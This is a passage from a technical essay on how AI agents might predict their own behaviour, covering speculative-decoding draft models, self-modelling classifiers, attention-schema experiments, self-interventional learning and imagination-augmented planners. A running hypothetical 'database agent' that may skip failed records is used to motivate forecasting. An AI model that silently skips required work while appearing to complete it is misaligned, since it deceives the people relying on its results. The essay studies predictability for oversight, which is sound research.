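Leviathan and colleagues measured acceptance rates mostly between 0.5 and 0.9 for draft models about a hundredth of the main system's size. For LaMDA, a dialogue model with 137 billion parameters, the rate was 0.57 with a draft model of 100 million parameters and 0.74 with one of 8 billion. So a draft model less than a thousandth of LaMDA's size matched much of its behaviour, and making the draft model 80 times larger raised the rate by only 0.17.

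Most of these draft models were existing small models that nobody had trained to imitate the main system. They agreed with it largely because both had learned the same language from similar data. Even a *bigram* table, which predicts each token only from the one before, had an acceptance rate of 0.2 on English-to-German translation. Much of the acceptance rate therefore reflects how predictable the text is. Stanton and colleagues' control, a copy made from a different teacher, would help show how much of the rate reflects knowledge of the main system in particular.

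### Speed-ups and acceptance since 2024

Early methods that drafted with the model's own layers gave moderate speed-ups. LayerSkip made Llama models 1.34 to 2.16 times as fast, depending on the task. *MatFormer*'s smallest nested copy gave a speed-up of 1.11 to 1.14 times, compared with 1.08 to 1.10 times for a separately trained draft model of the same size.

Newer systems often use a small add-on network that reads the main system's internal state and predicts the next tokens from that. EAGLE is a widely used series of such drafts. Other systems have *multi-token prediction*, where developers build the extra predictor into the model and train the two together. Zeng and Zanette (2026), in *Speculative Decoding Is Less Speculative Than You Think*, compare these with separate draft models, on one request at a time. These are some of their results for the standard methods:

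| Main system | Draft | Tokens per check | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-70B | separate model, 8 billion parameters | 7.18 | 1.63 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | separate model, 1 billion parameters | 5.41 | 2.08 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | EAGLE-3 | 4.07 | 3.28 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | multi-token prediction | 3.39 | 2.20 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | EAGLE-4 | 4.29 | 3.19 |
| Nemotron-3.5-120B | EAGLE-4 | 5.53 | 2.81 |

The simple formula doesn't convert the token counts into acceptance rates here, because the draft models propose several alternative continuations at once. For Llama, the draft models with the longest accepted stretches gave the smallest speed-ups because they took longer to run. A developer who wants speed will therefore often choose a less accurate draft model than the best available, but a high-stakes decision might justify using the slower one as a self-model.

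Published comparisons between drafts also depend heavily on training and testing methods. Zhou and colleagues compared four kinds of draft on school maths problems. In the original papers, the gap between the fastest and slowest was 4.60 times the main system's normal speed. When the researchers retrained all four on the same data and tested them identically, the gap fell to 1.53 times that speed.

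The gains shrink when many users are served at once, because the processor has less spare capacity. In *SPEED-Bench*, Abramovich, Ashkenazi and colleagues (2026) served 32 requests together and had each draft propose three tokens, so a check could produce at most four. With a 1-billion-parameter draft model, Llama 3.3 70B produced 2.44 tokens per check and ran 1.60 times as fast as it did without a draft. If every drafted token had the same chance of being accepted, the acceptance rate would be about 0.68. Drafts that copied earlier stretches of text made the system slower than having no draft.

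In the same experiments, fidelity varied with the subject. Qwen3-Next, using its built-in predictor, produced 3.34 tokens per check on coding and 2.09 on role-play, or acceptance rates of roughly 0.88 and 0.57. *The Disparate Impacts of Speculative Decoding* (2025) also reports that some tasks consistently gain less speed than others.

Some failures come from shortcuts in the draft's design. To save time, EAGLE-3 drafts usually choose from only about 32,000 tokens. On multilingual text, around 22% of the tokens the main system wrote were not on that list, so the draft could never predict them. A self-model would have the same problem if its possible reports left out "skip". Drafts for another model, GPT-OSS 120B, quickly became less accurate on inputs longer than those in their training, though adjusting how they encode positions in the text recovered much of the lost accuracy. An agent two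 hours into a database job will have a long history, so its self-model could have this problem too.

A sampled choice depends on random numbers as well as on the model. Zeng and Zanette's own method generates these numbers before drafting, so the draft can use them to predict which token will come out. This made the systems up to 24.6% faster than the standard methods without changing the probabilities of what they wrote. In principle, a self-model could use the same method to predict a single action and not just its probability. But it would need to know the random numbers that the agent will use at the moment of decision, and small differences in the text before then would change which action those numbers lead to.

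### From the next token to a later decision

A draft model has an easier task than the database agent's self-model because it continues a text that already exists, while a self-model has to start from a description of a situation that hasn't happened. Newer draft models can also use the main system's internal state at that point in the text. To give a self-model the same kind of internal state, the main system would first have to process the description.

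The main system also corrects the draft after every few tokens, so mistakes don't build up as they can when a self-model works through a long task. For a forecast, the copy only needs to skip the records about as often as the main system does. Its wording can differ, since two runs of the main system would often differ too. An acceptance rate for single tokens doesn't measure whether the two skip the records at similar rates.

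Speculative decoding also provides no evidence about whether an agent can use a self-model well. The decoding program calls the draft model at every step by a fixed rule, so the main system never has to decide when a forecast would be useful, write a query or act on a report.

Acceptance rates are least informative about rare situations, because they are averages over ordinary text, where many tokens are easy to predict. If locked databases with failing records made up one in 10,000 of the test cases, a copy that was wrong about all of them would score only 0.01 percentage points lower. The same problem arises within a single message. If an agent writes 200 tokens about the failed records and only one determines whether it skips them, a copy could match the other 199 and still predict the wrong decision.

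Agreement also tends to be lowest where the main system is least certain of the next token. *PARD-2* (2026) reports a strong correlation between the main system's confidence in a token and the chance of acceptance. Zhou and colleagues found that the main system's probabilities were more spread out at rejected positions than in the accepted stretches before them. Among their ten benchmarks, the probabilities were most spread out on SWE-Bench, which consists of repairs to real software projects and is the closest of the ten to the database job. They were least spread out on LiveCodeBench, another coding benchmark, so a good result on "coding" in general may not carry over to an agent's work.

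An experiment by Hinton and colleagues gives some reason to hope that a copy can handle cases it has never seen. They removed every image of a 3 from the transfer set before distilling their digit classifier. The copy still recognised most of the threes in the test set, misreading 133 of 1,010, because the soft targets for other digits had included small probabilities of a 3, which carried information about what a 3 looks like. Most of the errors came from a single parameter that made the copy predict "3" too rarely. After the researchers raised that parameter, the copy misread only 14.

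A reduced copy of the database agent might fail in a similar way, learning which circumstances make skipping more likely but underestimating how often it happens. Hinton and colleagues chose their correction using test images that included threes. To make a similar correction, someone would need examples of the main system handling failed records on a locked database. They could build such situations and run the main system many times in each one. With 100 runs, a true skipping rate of 30% would usually produce a measured rate between 21% and 39%. The reduced copy was supposed to make these full runs unnecessary, although one set of them could serve for many forecasts until the main system changes.

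## Networks trained to predict their own internal states

Distillation and pruning fit a copy to a main system whose behaviour is already fixed. Training can also change the main system so that it is easier for a self-model to predict. *Unexpected Benefits of Self-Modeling in Neural Systems* (Premakumar, Vaiana and colleagues, 2024) reports signs of this in small networks trained to predict some of their own internal states while learning another task.

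The networks were classifiers, which sort inputs into categories. For each input, every artificial neuron computes a number, its *activation*, and passes it on to the next layer. One classifier takes a 28 × 28 pixel image from MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. It computes the activations of up to 512 neurons in a middle layer and turns them into ten scores, one for each digit. In the self-modelling version, the last layer also produces one number for each of these neurons, which should equal the neuron's activation.

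Training reduces a weighted sum of two losses:

*L* = *u* · *L*₁ + *v* · (1/*n*) Σ (*â*ᵢ − *a*ᵢ)²

*L*₁ measures how badly the network classifies the input. The second part is the average squared difference between the *n* activations *a*ᵢ and the network's predictions of them, *â*ᵢ. The self-modelling weight *v* sets how much this second part counts.

Training a classifier normally can't change the right answers, since the label of each picture is fixed. But the activations depend on the network's own parameters, so training can reduce the second loss by improving the predictions, changing the activations, or both. Suppose a neuron has an activation of 4 and the last layer predicts half of that, giving a squared error of 4. If the last layer learns to predict three quarters of the activation, the squared error falls to 1. It also falls to 1 if the earlier layer learns to halve the activation,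 because the activation is then 2 and the prediction 1.

The second loss therefore favours networks with small or regular activations. A network whose activations never changed would be perfectly predictable, but it couldn't distinguish a 3 from an 8. The classification loss prevents this unless *v* is too large.

### Complexity and accuracy

Premakumar and colleagues trained each version of a network ten times on each of three tasks. The tasks used MNIST; CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs of ten kinds of object; and IMDB, a collection of film reviews to be classified as positive or negative. After training, they removed the extra outputs so that all the networks being compared had the same structure, then measured the networks' complexity in two ways.

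The simpler measure is the spread (standard deviation) of the last layer's parameters. A narrow spread means that many parameters are close to zero, so the activations they multiply have little effect on the network's output.

The other is the *real log canonical threshold* (RLCT), which roughly counts the parameters that matter. A trained network usually has neighbouring parameter settings that work almost as well. As the permitted increase in loss, ε, gets smaller, the volume of these settings shrinks approximately like ε^λ, where λ is the RLCT. For a model with two parameters and a loss of *x*² + *y*², the permitted settings form a circle of area πε, so λ is 1. If the loss is *x*², *y* can take any value and the permitted area is proportional to √ε, so λ is ½. Each parameter that contributes a squared term like these to the loss adds ½ to λ.

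Self-modelling reduced both the RLCT and the spread on all three tasks. Raising the self-modelling weight generally reduced the RLCT further. The spread also narrowed further on IMDB and in most of the MNIST networks, but it showed no steady trend on CIFAR-10.

The RLCT values are estimates, because nobody can calculate the exact value for most networks. The researchers sampled parameter settings near the trained one and chose the sampling method's settings partly by judging whether the loss curves looked right. The sampling scored low on a standard check, which they attributed to a fixed step size. The spread also fell, which is useful support because it needs no such estimate.

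Accuracy changed little in most cases. It was close to 100% on MNIST with or without self-modelling, did not improve on CIFAR-10, and rose slightly on IMDB. But the MNIST networks with only 64 or 128 neurons in the middle layer largely failed to learn the digits when the self-modelling weight was 20 or 50. Their RLCT estimates were also anomalous, presumably because training had not reached a good solution. A developer who wanted a more predictable system would therefore have to find a suitable weight for each network.

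### The regularisation dispute

*Regularisation* is any pressure during training that keeps a network simple. Engineers often use *weight decay*, which adds the sum of the squared parameters to the loss. *Activation regularisation* adds the sum of the squared activations instead.

*Self-prediction acts as an emergent regularizer*, an online post about the experiment, argued that self-modelling differs from weight decay because its effect depends on the data. A reader replied that activation regularisation also depends on the data and would be a better comparison. If the network always predicted that its activations were zero, the second loss would be the average squared activation. Training would reduce this loss by making the activations small, so the network would get simpler without having modelled anything about itself.

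The researchers answered by writing out the loss for a last layer that reads the same activations it has to predict. Let *a* be the list of activations, *W* the table of parameters that multiplies it, and *b* a list of constants that the layer adds. The prediction is *Wa* + *b*, so the squared error is

‖*Wa* + *b* − *a*‖² = ‖(*W* − *I*)*a* + *b*‖²

where *I* is the identity matrix, which leaves a list unchanged. They agreed that this resembles activation regularisation, with a strength that depends on how far *W* is from *I*. With one neuron and *b* = 0, the loss is *a*² when *W* is 0, 0.25*a*² when *W* is 0.5, and 0.01*a*² when *W* is 0.9. The pressure to shrink the activation fades as the prediction improves.

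They also argued that the resemblance is incomplete, because *W* and the activations change together during training. If *b* is zero and each column of *A* holds the activations for one input, the gradient that adjusts *W* is 2(*W* − *I*)*AA*ᵀ, which depends on how the activations vary together. However, the reader's objection concerned how training changes the activations. For a given *W*, the gradient that adjusts them is 2(*W* − *I*)ᵀ(*W* − *I*)*a*, which shrinks activation patterns that the last layer predicts badly and leaves alone those it predicts well. So self-modelling acts like a selective form of activation regularisation.

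Only an experiment can show whether the selectivity matters. The reader suggested training the same networks with ordinary activation regularisation and comparing the two complexity measures. The researchers said they would do this, but the 2024 paper compares self-modelling networks only with networks that had no second task.

The spread of the last layer's parameters got narrower, which doesn't fit the simplest version of the objection. If training had halved all the activations, those parameters would have had to be twice as large to produce the same digit scores. Activation regularisation could still explain the narrower spread if it switched some neurons off entirely, since the parameters applied to those neurons' outputs would then stay close to their small starting values.

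### Copying as self-prediction

The last layer can also solve the second task by copying the activations. If *W* = *I* and *b* = 0, every prediction equals the activation and the loss for that task is zero. This doesn't interfere with classification, because the ten digit scores have their own parameters. Another exchange under the post was about why training doesn't reach this solution.

The researchers reported that *W* moves towards *I* but stays measurably different from it. They attributed this to local optima, settings that no small change would improve, even if a distant setting would be better. That explanation seems inconsistent with their gradient formula. Training stops adjusting *W* only when (*W* − *I*)*AA*ᵀ = 0, which requires (*W* − *I*)*A* = 0, meaning that the predictions match the activations for every training input. The last layer therefore can't settle on an imperfect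 prediction, although training may end before the predictions match.

*W* can differ from *I* even when the predictions are perfect. For example, if two neurons always have the same activation, the last layer can predict each from the other. A difference between *W* and *I* is therefore not evidence that the network has learned anything about itself beyond how to copy. Once the predictions are perfect, the pressure on the activations disappears, so any lasting simplification must have happened earlier in training.

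On CIFAR-10, the last layer also had to predict activations from the layer before the one it reads, so copying its input is less useful. The researchers reported that the benefits persisted when they moved the target to earlier layers, so the simplification probably doesn't depend on copying.

A self-model that copies activations is accurate, but it represents only the system's current state. It saves no computation, because the main system has already computed the activations by the time the last layer outputs them. In the largest MNIST network, it adds about 262,000 parameters to the classifier's own 407,000 or so. The database agent could not use such a self-model to find out whether it would skip the failed records. It would first have to process a description of the failure, and the self-model would then output only the internal state produced by that description.

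### Attention schemas

The experiment grew out of *attention schema theory*, which the paper's co-author Michael Graziano, a neuroscientist, helped to develop. The theory holds that the brain has a simplified model of its own attention, much as it has a simplified model of the body, and uses it to predict and steer attention. This *attention schema* represents only what attention is on, how it tends to move and what follows from it, without the detail of how neurons compete. The theory also proposes an explanation of consciousness, but experiments with artificial agents based on it test only its claims about control and social behaviour.

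Many neural networks have a mechanism also called attention that scores the parts of an input. Parts with higher scores have more influence on the rest of the computation. This mechanism differs a good deal from attention in the brain, but in both cases a system that could predict its own attention would have some information about its next action.

The theory predicts that an agent without an attention schema can still attend to things but controls its attention less well. A 2021 experiment by Andrew Wilterson and Graziano supports this for an agent working alone. According to *Social Neuro AI* (2021), the agent did much better on a simple task of perception and movement with an attention schema than without one. The theory also predicts that a schema helps an agent model the attention of others, because the theory attributes this ability and the control of one's own attention to the same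 machinery.

In *Attention Schema in Neural Agents* (2023), Liu, Bolotta and colleagues tested the idea on groups of agents. They compared five ways of connecting an attention mechanism to a *recurrent network*, which keeps a memory from one moment to the next. In the version that follows the theory, the recurrent network receives the attention mechanism's output and learns to predict the final output. It also produces a mask of ones and zeros that switches individual attention scores on or off, so the self-model helps determine the state it predicts.

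In Liu and colleagues' first task, GhostRun, several agents with a limited view had to avoid randomly moving ghosts, and each lost points for every ghost that any agent could see. In the second, two agents shared a reward for cleaning a maze quickly. The version with the attention schema performed best in both tasks, and on GhostRun it also performed best in surroundings that differed from those in training. But the researchers call the results preliminary and the advantages "marginal".

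Premakumar and colleagues say this experiment showed a modest gain on a solo task and a large one in cooperation, but the paper by Liu and colleagues reports no solo task. Without one, it's hard to tell whether the schema helped the agents predict each other or just look in the right place. An agent that keeps better track of ghosts would score higher even if it ignored its teammates. Liu and colleagues left for future work the question of whether the recurrent network can represent another agent's attention.

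One of the two best variants of the schema version passed the recurrent network's prediction to the part of the agent that chooses actions, in place of the attention mechanism's real output. The prediction was apparently close enough to substitute for it. However, the agent still had to run its attention mechanism to make the prediction, so this doesn't show that a schema can save computation.

### Whether other systems can predict such a network

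Premakumar and colleagues suggest that a network that makes itself easier to self-model should also be easier for others to model. They compare such networks to dancers who can sense each other's moves, and the online post suggests that human overseers could benefit too. Their experiment didn't test this, because it included no second network or human observer. Normandale, Afsharnia and colleagues (2026), in *Frontiers of Self-Attention and Artificial Consciousness*, nonetheless cite the paper as demonstrating that models with an attention schema become more predictable to others.

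Farrell, Ziman and Graziano (2024), in *Testing Components of the Attention Schema Theory in Artificial Neural Networks*, did test a version of it. They trained networks to distinguish two kinds of picture, such as golf balls and garbage trucks, with or without an attention schema adapted from Liu and colleagues. They then recorded these "sender" networks' attention scores and scrambled a copy of each record. "Receiver" networks, which had learned a different pair of pictures, had to tell the real records from the scrambled ones after further training of their final layers. Random guessing would be right 50% of the time. The average scores over 27 measurements were:

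| | Receiver without schema | Receiver with schema |
|---|---|---|
| Sender without schema | 52.8% | 54.6% |
| Sender with schema | 70.6% | 80.9% |

A schema in the sender made the larger difference, adding about 18 points when the receiver had no schema and 26 when it had one. A schema in the receiver added 10 points when the sender also had one. When the sender had none, it added less than 2 points, which is within the margin of error.

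The sender's advantage may come from the mask rather than the prediction task. Only senders with a schema had a mask, and the researchers recorded their attention scores after it had set some of them to zero. If the zeros form a pattern, scrambling breaks it up, and a receiver could learn to spot the broken pattern without the sender being more predictable in any deeper sense. The prediction task also accounted for only 5% of the weight in the senders' training. Training senders with the mask but no prediction task could separate the two explanations.

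Farrell and colleagues checked whether schema networks are better at learning a second task, perhaps because they have more parts. They retrained both kinds of network on new pairs of pictures and found no significant difference. General learning ability is therefore an unlikely explanation for the receivers' results, but the test doesn't address the mask.

Telling real attention from scrambled attention is also very different from predicting what a network will do. The researchers' third experiment came closer to testing prediction. Two networks took turns colouring the same image, each choosing its pixels without knowing the other's current choice. Their shared reward rose with each newly coloured pixel and fell when they chose the same ones. Pairs earned an average of 2.04 when both networks had a schema, 1.91 when only one did, and 1.76 when neither did. The average overlap changed proportionally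 less, falling from 57.8 pixels when neither network had a schema to 54.5 when both did.

In the mixed pairs, the network with the schema coloured few pixels and its partner coloured more and more. Farrell and colleagues take this as a sign that the partner had learned to predict the schema network. But when one network colours few pixels, its partner could colour more with little risk of collision, even without predicting where those few would be. The researchers did not have either network predict the other's choices, which would have been a more direct test.

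Another test would be to distil a self-modelling network and an ordinary one into small networks of the same size, and compare how closely each copy matches its original on new inputs. If self-modelling makes a network easier for others to predict, its copy should have higher fidelity. The originals would need similar accuracy, because two accurate networks often agree anyway. A positive result would matter for the database agent, because a smaller copy could then forecast its behaviour equally well. A lower RLCT suggests this might happen, but the RLCT counts how many parameters matter near one trained setting and does not directly measure how well a smaller network could reproduce the outputs.

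So far, there is better evidence that self-modelling simplifies a network than that it helps others predict the network. The company AE Studio funded the studies by Premakumar and colleagues and by Farrell and colleagues, and Graziano and Ziman co-wrote both, so an independent replication would be valuable.

### Learning from experiments on one's own parts

The self-models described so far predict states that occur while the network runs normally. Tomaszewski's *self-interventional learning* is closer to what the database agent needs, because it predicts the effects that a change would have if it were made. The data come from experiments that the system performs on itself, as with the robot that worked out its own body plan.

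His artificial network has 24 components. He measures the effect of switching some of them off as the average squared change in the output over thousands of inputs, divided by the output's normal variance. The self-model that learns to predict these effects is a separate program based on decision trees. It is neither a copy nor a part of the main network, and training it doesn't alter that network.

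All versions of the self-model had data on switching off each component alone. Tomaszewski varied how many pairs of components the network had also switched off together. Increasing the number from 4 pairs to 56, about a fifth of the 276 possible pairs, reduced the average error on untried pairs from 0.0335 to 0.0148. The rank correlation between predicted and true effects rose from 0.63 to 0.88. The error fell in 29 of 30 runs with newly generated networks.

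Pairs matter because the effect of removing two components isn't always the sum of their separate effects. Some components back each other up, so the network can lose either one with little harm, but losing both does serious harm. Others work only together, so once one is gone, removing the second does no further damage. In an earlier experiment with 20 networks, the self-model correctly identified whether the combined effect was larger or smaller than the sum for 58 of 60 backup pairs, but for only 18% of the pairs that work together.

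The simpler alternative was a memory that stores the effect of each single removal and adds the two effects to predict the result of a pair. In that experiment, its average error on untried changes was 0.004, compared with 0.027 for the self-model, because most pairs had no interaction. On a small set of pairs with strong interactions, the self-model was more accurate, with an error of 0.028 compared with 0.054 for the memory.

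The same division appeared when Tomaszewski used the predictions to make decisions. The system had to choose which of six pairs it could switch off with the least harm, and he scored each choice from 0 for the best pair to 1 for the worst. The self-model averaged 0.26 and the memory 0.29, a difference that could easily be due to chance (*p* = 0.24). The self-model did better on decisions involving backup pairs (0.01 against 0.33), and the memory did better on decisions without strong interactions (0.01 against 0.21). Both did badly on decisions involving components that work only together.

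A learned self-model is therefore most useful where simple rules fail, but a system has to detect those cases. Tomaszewski suggests that a practical system may need to choose between the self-model and the memory for each decision. He also tried a rule for choosing which pairs to test that favoured similar or apparently important components, but it worked no better than choosing pairs at random.

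The approach would be harder to apply to a large model. A network with 1,000 components has almost 500,000 pairs, and every test requires running the altered network on many inputs. The self-model also predicts only the average size of a change in the outputs. It could predict that switching off some component would strongly affect the database agent, but not whether the agent would then be more likely to skip the failed records.

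## Planning with a small copy of one's own policy

An agent that plans several steps ahead has to make assumptions about its later actions. Many planners assume they will be free to take the best action each time. In *World-models containing self-models*, Dewey describes a case where this assumption leads to a bad choice that the agent never learns to avoid.

The agent in his example repeats a task in episodes, and its surroundings reset after each one. It learns an *environment model*, which takes a state and an action and predicts the next state and the reward. To choose an action, the agent builds a tree of possible action sequences and follows the sequence with the highest predicted total reward. One action gives a fairly large reward but forces the agent to do nothing for the rest of the episode.

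Suppose an episode has ten steps and an ordinary action earns 1 point. At the first step only, the agent can take a special action that earns 3 points, after which it is stuck and earns nothing. Taking only ordinary actions would earn 10 points in total, while taking the special action would earn 3. But every branch of the tree allows ordinary actions later, so the planner predicts 3 + 9 = 12 points for the special action and takes it.

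Training on more episodes doesn't help. The environment model correctly learns where the special action leads and what happens when the agent does nothing. But it takes the agent's actions as inputs and doesn't predict them, so it never learns that the special action leads to the agent doing nothing, and the plan can be wrong even if each of the model's predictions is correct.

Dewey fixes this by adding a model that predicts the next state from the current state alone. Since this model doesn't receive the action, it has to learn what the agent usually does in each state. The agent then uses the environment model for the action it is considering and the added model for all later steps. It now predicts 3 points for the special action and chooses the ordinary ones. This works only if the state contains some sign that the agent is stuck. If a stuck agent's state looked the same as a free agent's,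 the added model would predict a mixture of their next states.

The database agent has a milder form of the problem. Suppose accepting the job is worth 10 if the agent investigates the failed records, −30 if it skips them and −5 if it stops, and declining is worth 0. A planner that assumes free choice predicts that the agent will investigate, so it values the job at 10. With the agent's real probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10%, the job is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.3 × 30 − 0.1 × 5 = −3.5, so the agent should decline it.

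### Imagination-augmented agents

Dewey's added model combines the agent's behaviour with that of its surroundings. An agent can also model them separately, with one network choosing the imagined actions and another predicting their results. *Imagination-Augmented Agents for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Weber, Racanière and colleagues, 2017) describes an agent of this kind, built to play simple video games.

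The agent has five possible actions, and before every real move it imagines one short future, called a *rollout*, for each of them. The program sets the first action in each rollout so that all five are tried, and the environment model predicts the next image and reward. Then a small network, the *rollout policy*, chooses the next action based on the predicted image, the environment model predicts the result, and so on, usually for five steps.

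Another network, the *encoder*, reads each rollout from the last step to the first and summarises it as a list of numbers (512 in the main experiment). The researchers found that the reading direction made little difference. The agent joins the five summaries and passes them to the main policy, along with information taken directly from the real image. The main policy then gives the probabilities for the real move.

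The rollout policy is a reduced copy of the main policy. It learns by distillation while the main policy is still learning. For each real image *o*, the program adds this to the agent's training loss:

*L* = −λ Σ π(*a*|*o*) log π̂(*a*|*o*)

The sum is over the actions *a*. π is the main policy's probability for an action, π̂ is the rollout policy's, and λ sets the weight of this loss, which is the usual cross-entropy for soft targets. The program treats π as fixed when it computes the adjustments, so this loss changes only the rollout policy. In the self-modelling networks that Premakumar and colleagues trained, the prediction loss could also change the main network.

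This arrangement avoids two of the difficulties with self-models. Because the copy trains alongside the main policy, it doesn't go out of date as a copy made beforehand would. The main policy bases its choice on five imagined futures, but the copy learns to predict that choice from the image alone. Since the copy has no rollouts of its own, the regress stops after one level, as in Minsky's suggestion of an empty innermost model.

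Using the copy to choose imagined actions greatly reduces the number of predictions needed from the environment model. Five rollouts of five steps take 25 predictions. The program fixes five of the imagined actions, and the copy chooses the other 20. If the full agent chose those 20 instead, each choice would take 25 more predictions, adding 500 in total, and the agents inside those rollouts would still need a copy to choose their own actions.

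Weber and colleagues use a copy of the agent's own policy so that the rollouts will resemble what the agent would really do and will tend to lead to high rewards. They also suggest that the copy's imperfection may help by making the imagined actions more varied. One weakness is that the copy trains only on real images but has to act on predicted ones during a rollout.

### Results on Sokoban

In Sokoban, the player must push four boxes onto four targets in a small maze. Boxes can't be pulled, so one careless push can make a level unsolvable. The program generated a new level for each episode so the agents couldn't memorise solutions.

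With five-step rollouts, the imagination-augmented agent solved 85% of levels. A standard agent without rollouts solved under 60%, and a larger one, with slightly more parameters than the imagination-augmented agent, solved 70%. Results improved as rollouts lengthened from one step to three to five. With fifteen-step rollouts, the agent solved over 90% of levels but was much slower. The best agents needed about 50 moves to solve a level, but even a five-step rollout can be useful because it may reveal that a push is irreversible.

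The imagination-augmented agent also did better than the standard agent on levels harder than those it trained on. Both agents trained on levels with four boxes. On levels with seven boxes, the imagination-augmented agent solved 53% and the standard agent solved 23%.

Weber and colleagues also compared their agent with Monte Carlo tree search, a standard planning method that explores many possible sequences of moves. To solve 87% of levels, the search needed about 25,000 simulated steps per level, while their agent needed about 1,400. They attribute the difference to the rollout policy, which directs the imagined moves towards relevant situations. That is plausible, but the two methods also differ in other ways, including how they use simulation results.

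No experiment in the paper isolates the contribution of the distilled policy. One control replaced the environment model with a dummy that returned the current image unchanged, and the agent did far worse, so the model's predictions matter. Another control removed the encoder, but both kept the distilled rollout policy. The researchers say they also tried random and pretrained rollout policies and found distillation "particularly efficient", but they give no figures. They also don't report how often the copy chose the same action as the main policy.

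A second game, MiniPacman, illustrates the difference between a world model and a self-model. The researchers defined five tasks in the same maze, with different rewards for eating food, eating ghosts and so on. They used one environment model for all five, since the ghosts move in the same way whatever the agent is rewarded for. But they had to train the agent and its rollout policy separately for each task. The agent beat the control with the dummy environment model on four of the five tasks, scoring 334 points to 33 on the one that rewarded hunting ghosts.

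The researchers also tried the full-copy method on Sokoban by letting the trained agent play whole levels inside the environment model, running its usual short rollouts at every imagined move. If an attempt succeeded, the agent carried out the same moves in the real game. With up to ten attempts, this raised the share of solved levels from 87% to 95% and took about 4,000 simulated steps per level.

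The imagined games also provide a small test of how well a full copy forecasts the agent's success. The same network solved 83% of levels on its first imagined attempt and about 87% in the real game. The researchers attribute the gap to the environment model, which looked almost perfect but didn't match the game exactly. The gap would probably be wider for a long database job, which is much harder to simulate than Sokoban.

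### Errors over a rollout

Suppose the copy picks the main policy's action 95% of the time, and errors are independent. The chance that it matches every choice is 0.95⁵, or 77%, over five choices and 0.95¹⁵, or 46%, over fifteen. If the environment model also gets 2% of its predictions wrong, the chance of avoiding both kinds of error falls to 70% over five choices and 34% over fifteen.

A similar calculation limits how wrong the resulting forecast can be. Let *d* be the largest total variation distance between the copy's and the main policy's probabilities in any situation. Then, with a perfect environment model, the probabilities they imply for any event within *k* steps differ by at most

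1 − (1 − *d*)^*k*

To see why, imagine running the copy and the main policy side by side, with their random choices linked so that they agree as often as possible. If they have agreed so far, they agree on the next action with probability at least 1 − *d*. With *d* = 0.05, a forecast such as "the agent finishes the job" can be off by at most 23 percentage points after five steps and 54 after fifteen.

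These are worst cases. If the copy pushes two boxes in the opposite order, for instance, the level may still end the same way. But real errors aren't independent. One mismatch can make others more likely by leading the rollout into a situation that the main policy rarely reaches, where the copy has had little training.

Fifteen-step rollouts nevertheless worked better than five-step ones in Sokoban. If the copy was about 95% accurate, fewer than half of the longer rollouts would have matched what the agent went on to do. But an inaccurate rollout can still be informative. For example, it can reveal that a push would block a corridor, regardless of which moves the agent would have made next.

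The encoder may also limit the damage from errors. Weber and colleagues tested this with a deliberately poor environment model with fewer parameters. Errors built up over its rollouts until objects disappeared or appeared twice. The imagination-augmented agent did about as well with this model as with the good one. It did slightly better, which the researchers attributed to chance, though they couldn't rule out that the noise helped.

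They then removed the encoder. This version scored each action by adding the predicted rewards in its rollout to the estimated value of the final state, and it chose higher-scoring actions more often. With the good environment model it did about as well as the standard agent, but with the poor one it did far worse. The comparison doesn't fully isolate the effect of the encoder, because this version also lacked the direct input from the real image and so had nothing else to rely on when the rollouts were bad. Its results also came from a single agent.

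A simple example shows how a learned encoder can discount the late steps. Suppose the true reward at each step varies around zero with a variance of 1, and the predicted reward equals the true one plus an independent error. The best linear estimate of the true reward multiplies the prediction by 1/(1 + *e*), where *e* is the variance of the error. If *e* is 0.25 at the first step and 4 at the fifth, the multipliers are 0.8 and 0.2. A method that adds up the predictions gives both steps almost the same weight. An encoder can learn to give the late steps less weight because training adjusts its parameters to earn the agent more reward. The researchers concluded that their encoder had learned something like this, but they inferred it from the scores and didn't examine the encoder.

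A learned reader could correct a biased self-model in the same way. If the database agent's copy always predicts a 10% chance of skipping when the true chance is 30%, the main policy could learn to treat "10%" as 30%. But it would need to see the outcomes of many similar cases, and the database agent has rarely encountered failed records on a locked database.

### Learning which queries to send

The imagination-augmented agent learns to interpret the results of rollouts, but it has little control over what is simulated. The program always runs one rollout for each of the five actions, and the rollout policy imitates the agent whether or not that produces useful information. An agent could also learn what to simulate. Weber and colleagues credit Jürgen Schmidhuber's *On Learning to Think* (2015) with earlier discussing the general idea that an agent can learn to use an internal model in any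 way that helps.

Buesing, Weber and colleagues (2018), in *Learning and Querying Fast Generative Models for Reinforcement Learning*, tested a version of this on the Atari game Ms. Pac-Man. They first sped up the rollouts by using an environment model that predicts a compact summary of the next state without having to generate the image. This model was about five times as fast as one that predicts every image, and a version that also skips several time steps at once was almost 14 times as fast. The rollout policy takes the same summary as input.

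They then compared three rollout policies. The first chose actions at random. The second was a distilled copy of the main policy, as before. The third learned directly from the agent's rewards which actions were worth imagining.

The third method is hard to train because the rollout policy chooses a single action, which can't be adjusted slightly to see how the reward would change. The researchers therefore gave the environment model the rollout policy's probabilities, such as 70% left and 30% up, instead of a single action. A small change in the probabilities then produces a small change in the imagined future, so the rollout policy can be trained by calculating how its probabilities affect the agent's reward. The environment model had been trained only on single actions, so its predictions for mixtures might be unreliable. To reduce this problem, the researchers tried a penalty that pushed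 the probabilities towards 0 or 1.

The distilled copy did better than random actions, and the learned queries did slightly better than the distilled copy. This comparison is the closest to the experiment missing from the 2017 paper, and it suggests that a reduced copy helps. But Buesing and colleagues describe random actions as a strong baseline, and they report only learning curves for a single game.

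The result also suggests that the most faithful copy isn't necessarily the best one for planning. A rollout policy that learns from rewards isn't trained to imitate the agent. It may choose actions that the agent would never take, because their imagined results help the agent decide. The researchers also studied an agent that could alter the imagined behaviour of its surroundings as well as its own, for instance by making the ghosts in Ms. Pac-Man unusually hostile. Imagining the worst case could help the database agent prepare for trouble, but it wouldn't show how likely the agent is to skip the records.

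### Planning that develops during training

Designers gave all of these agents separate parts for imagining the future. A network without such parts might develop something similar if planning helps it earn rewards. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) presents evidence of this in another Sokoban agent. The agent is a three-layer recurrent network that does three rounds of computation before each move. It has no environment model or rollout policy, and it learned only from rewards.

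The researchers looked for two kinds of information about each square of the board. The first is whether, and from which direction, the agent will step onto it later in the level. The second is whether, and in which direction, the agent will push a box off it. Both depend on what the agent will do, so a network that represents them has a self-model in the broad sense.

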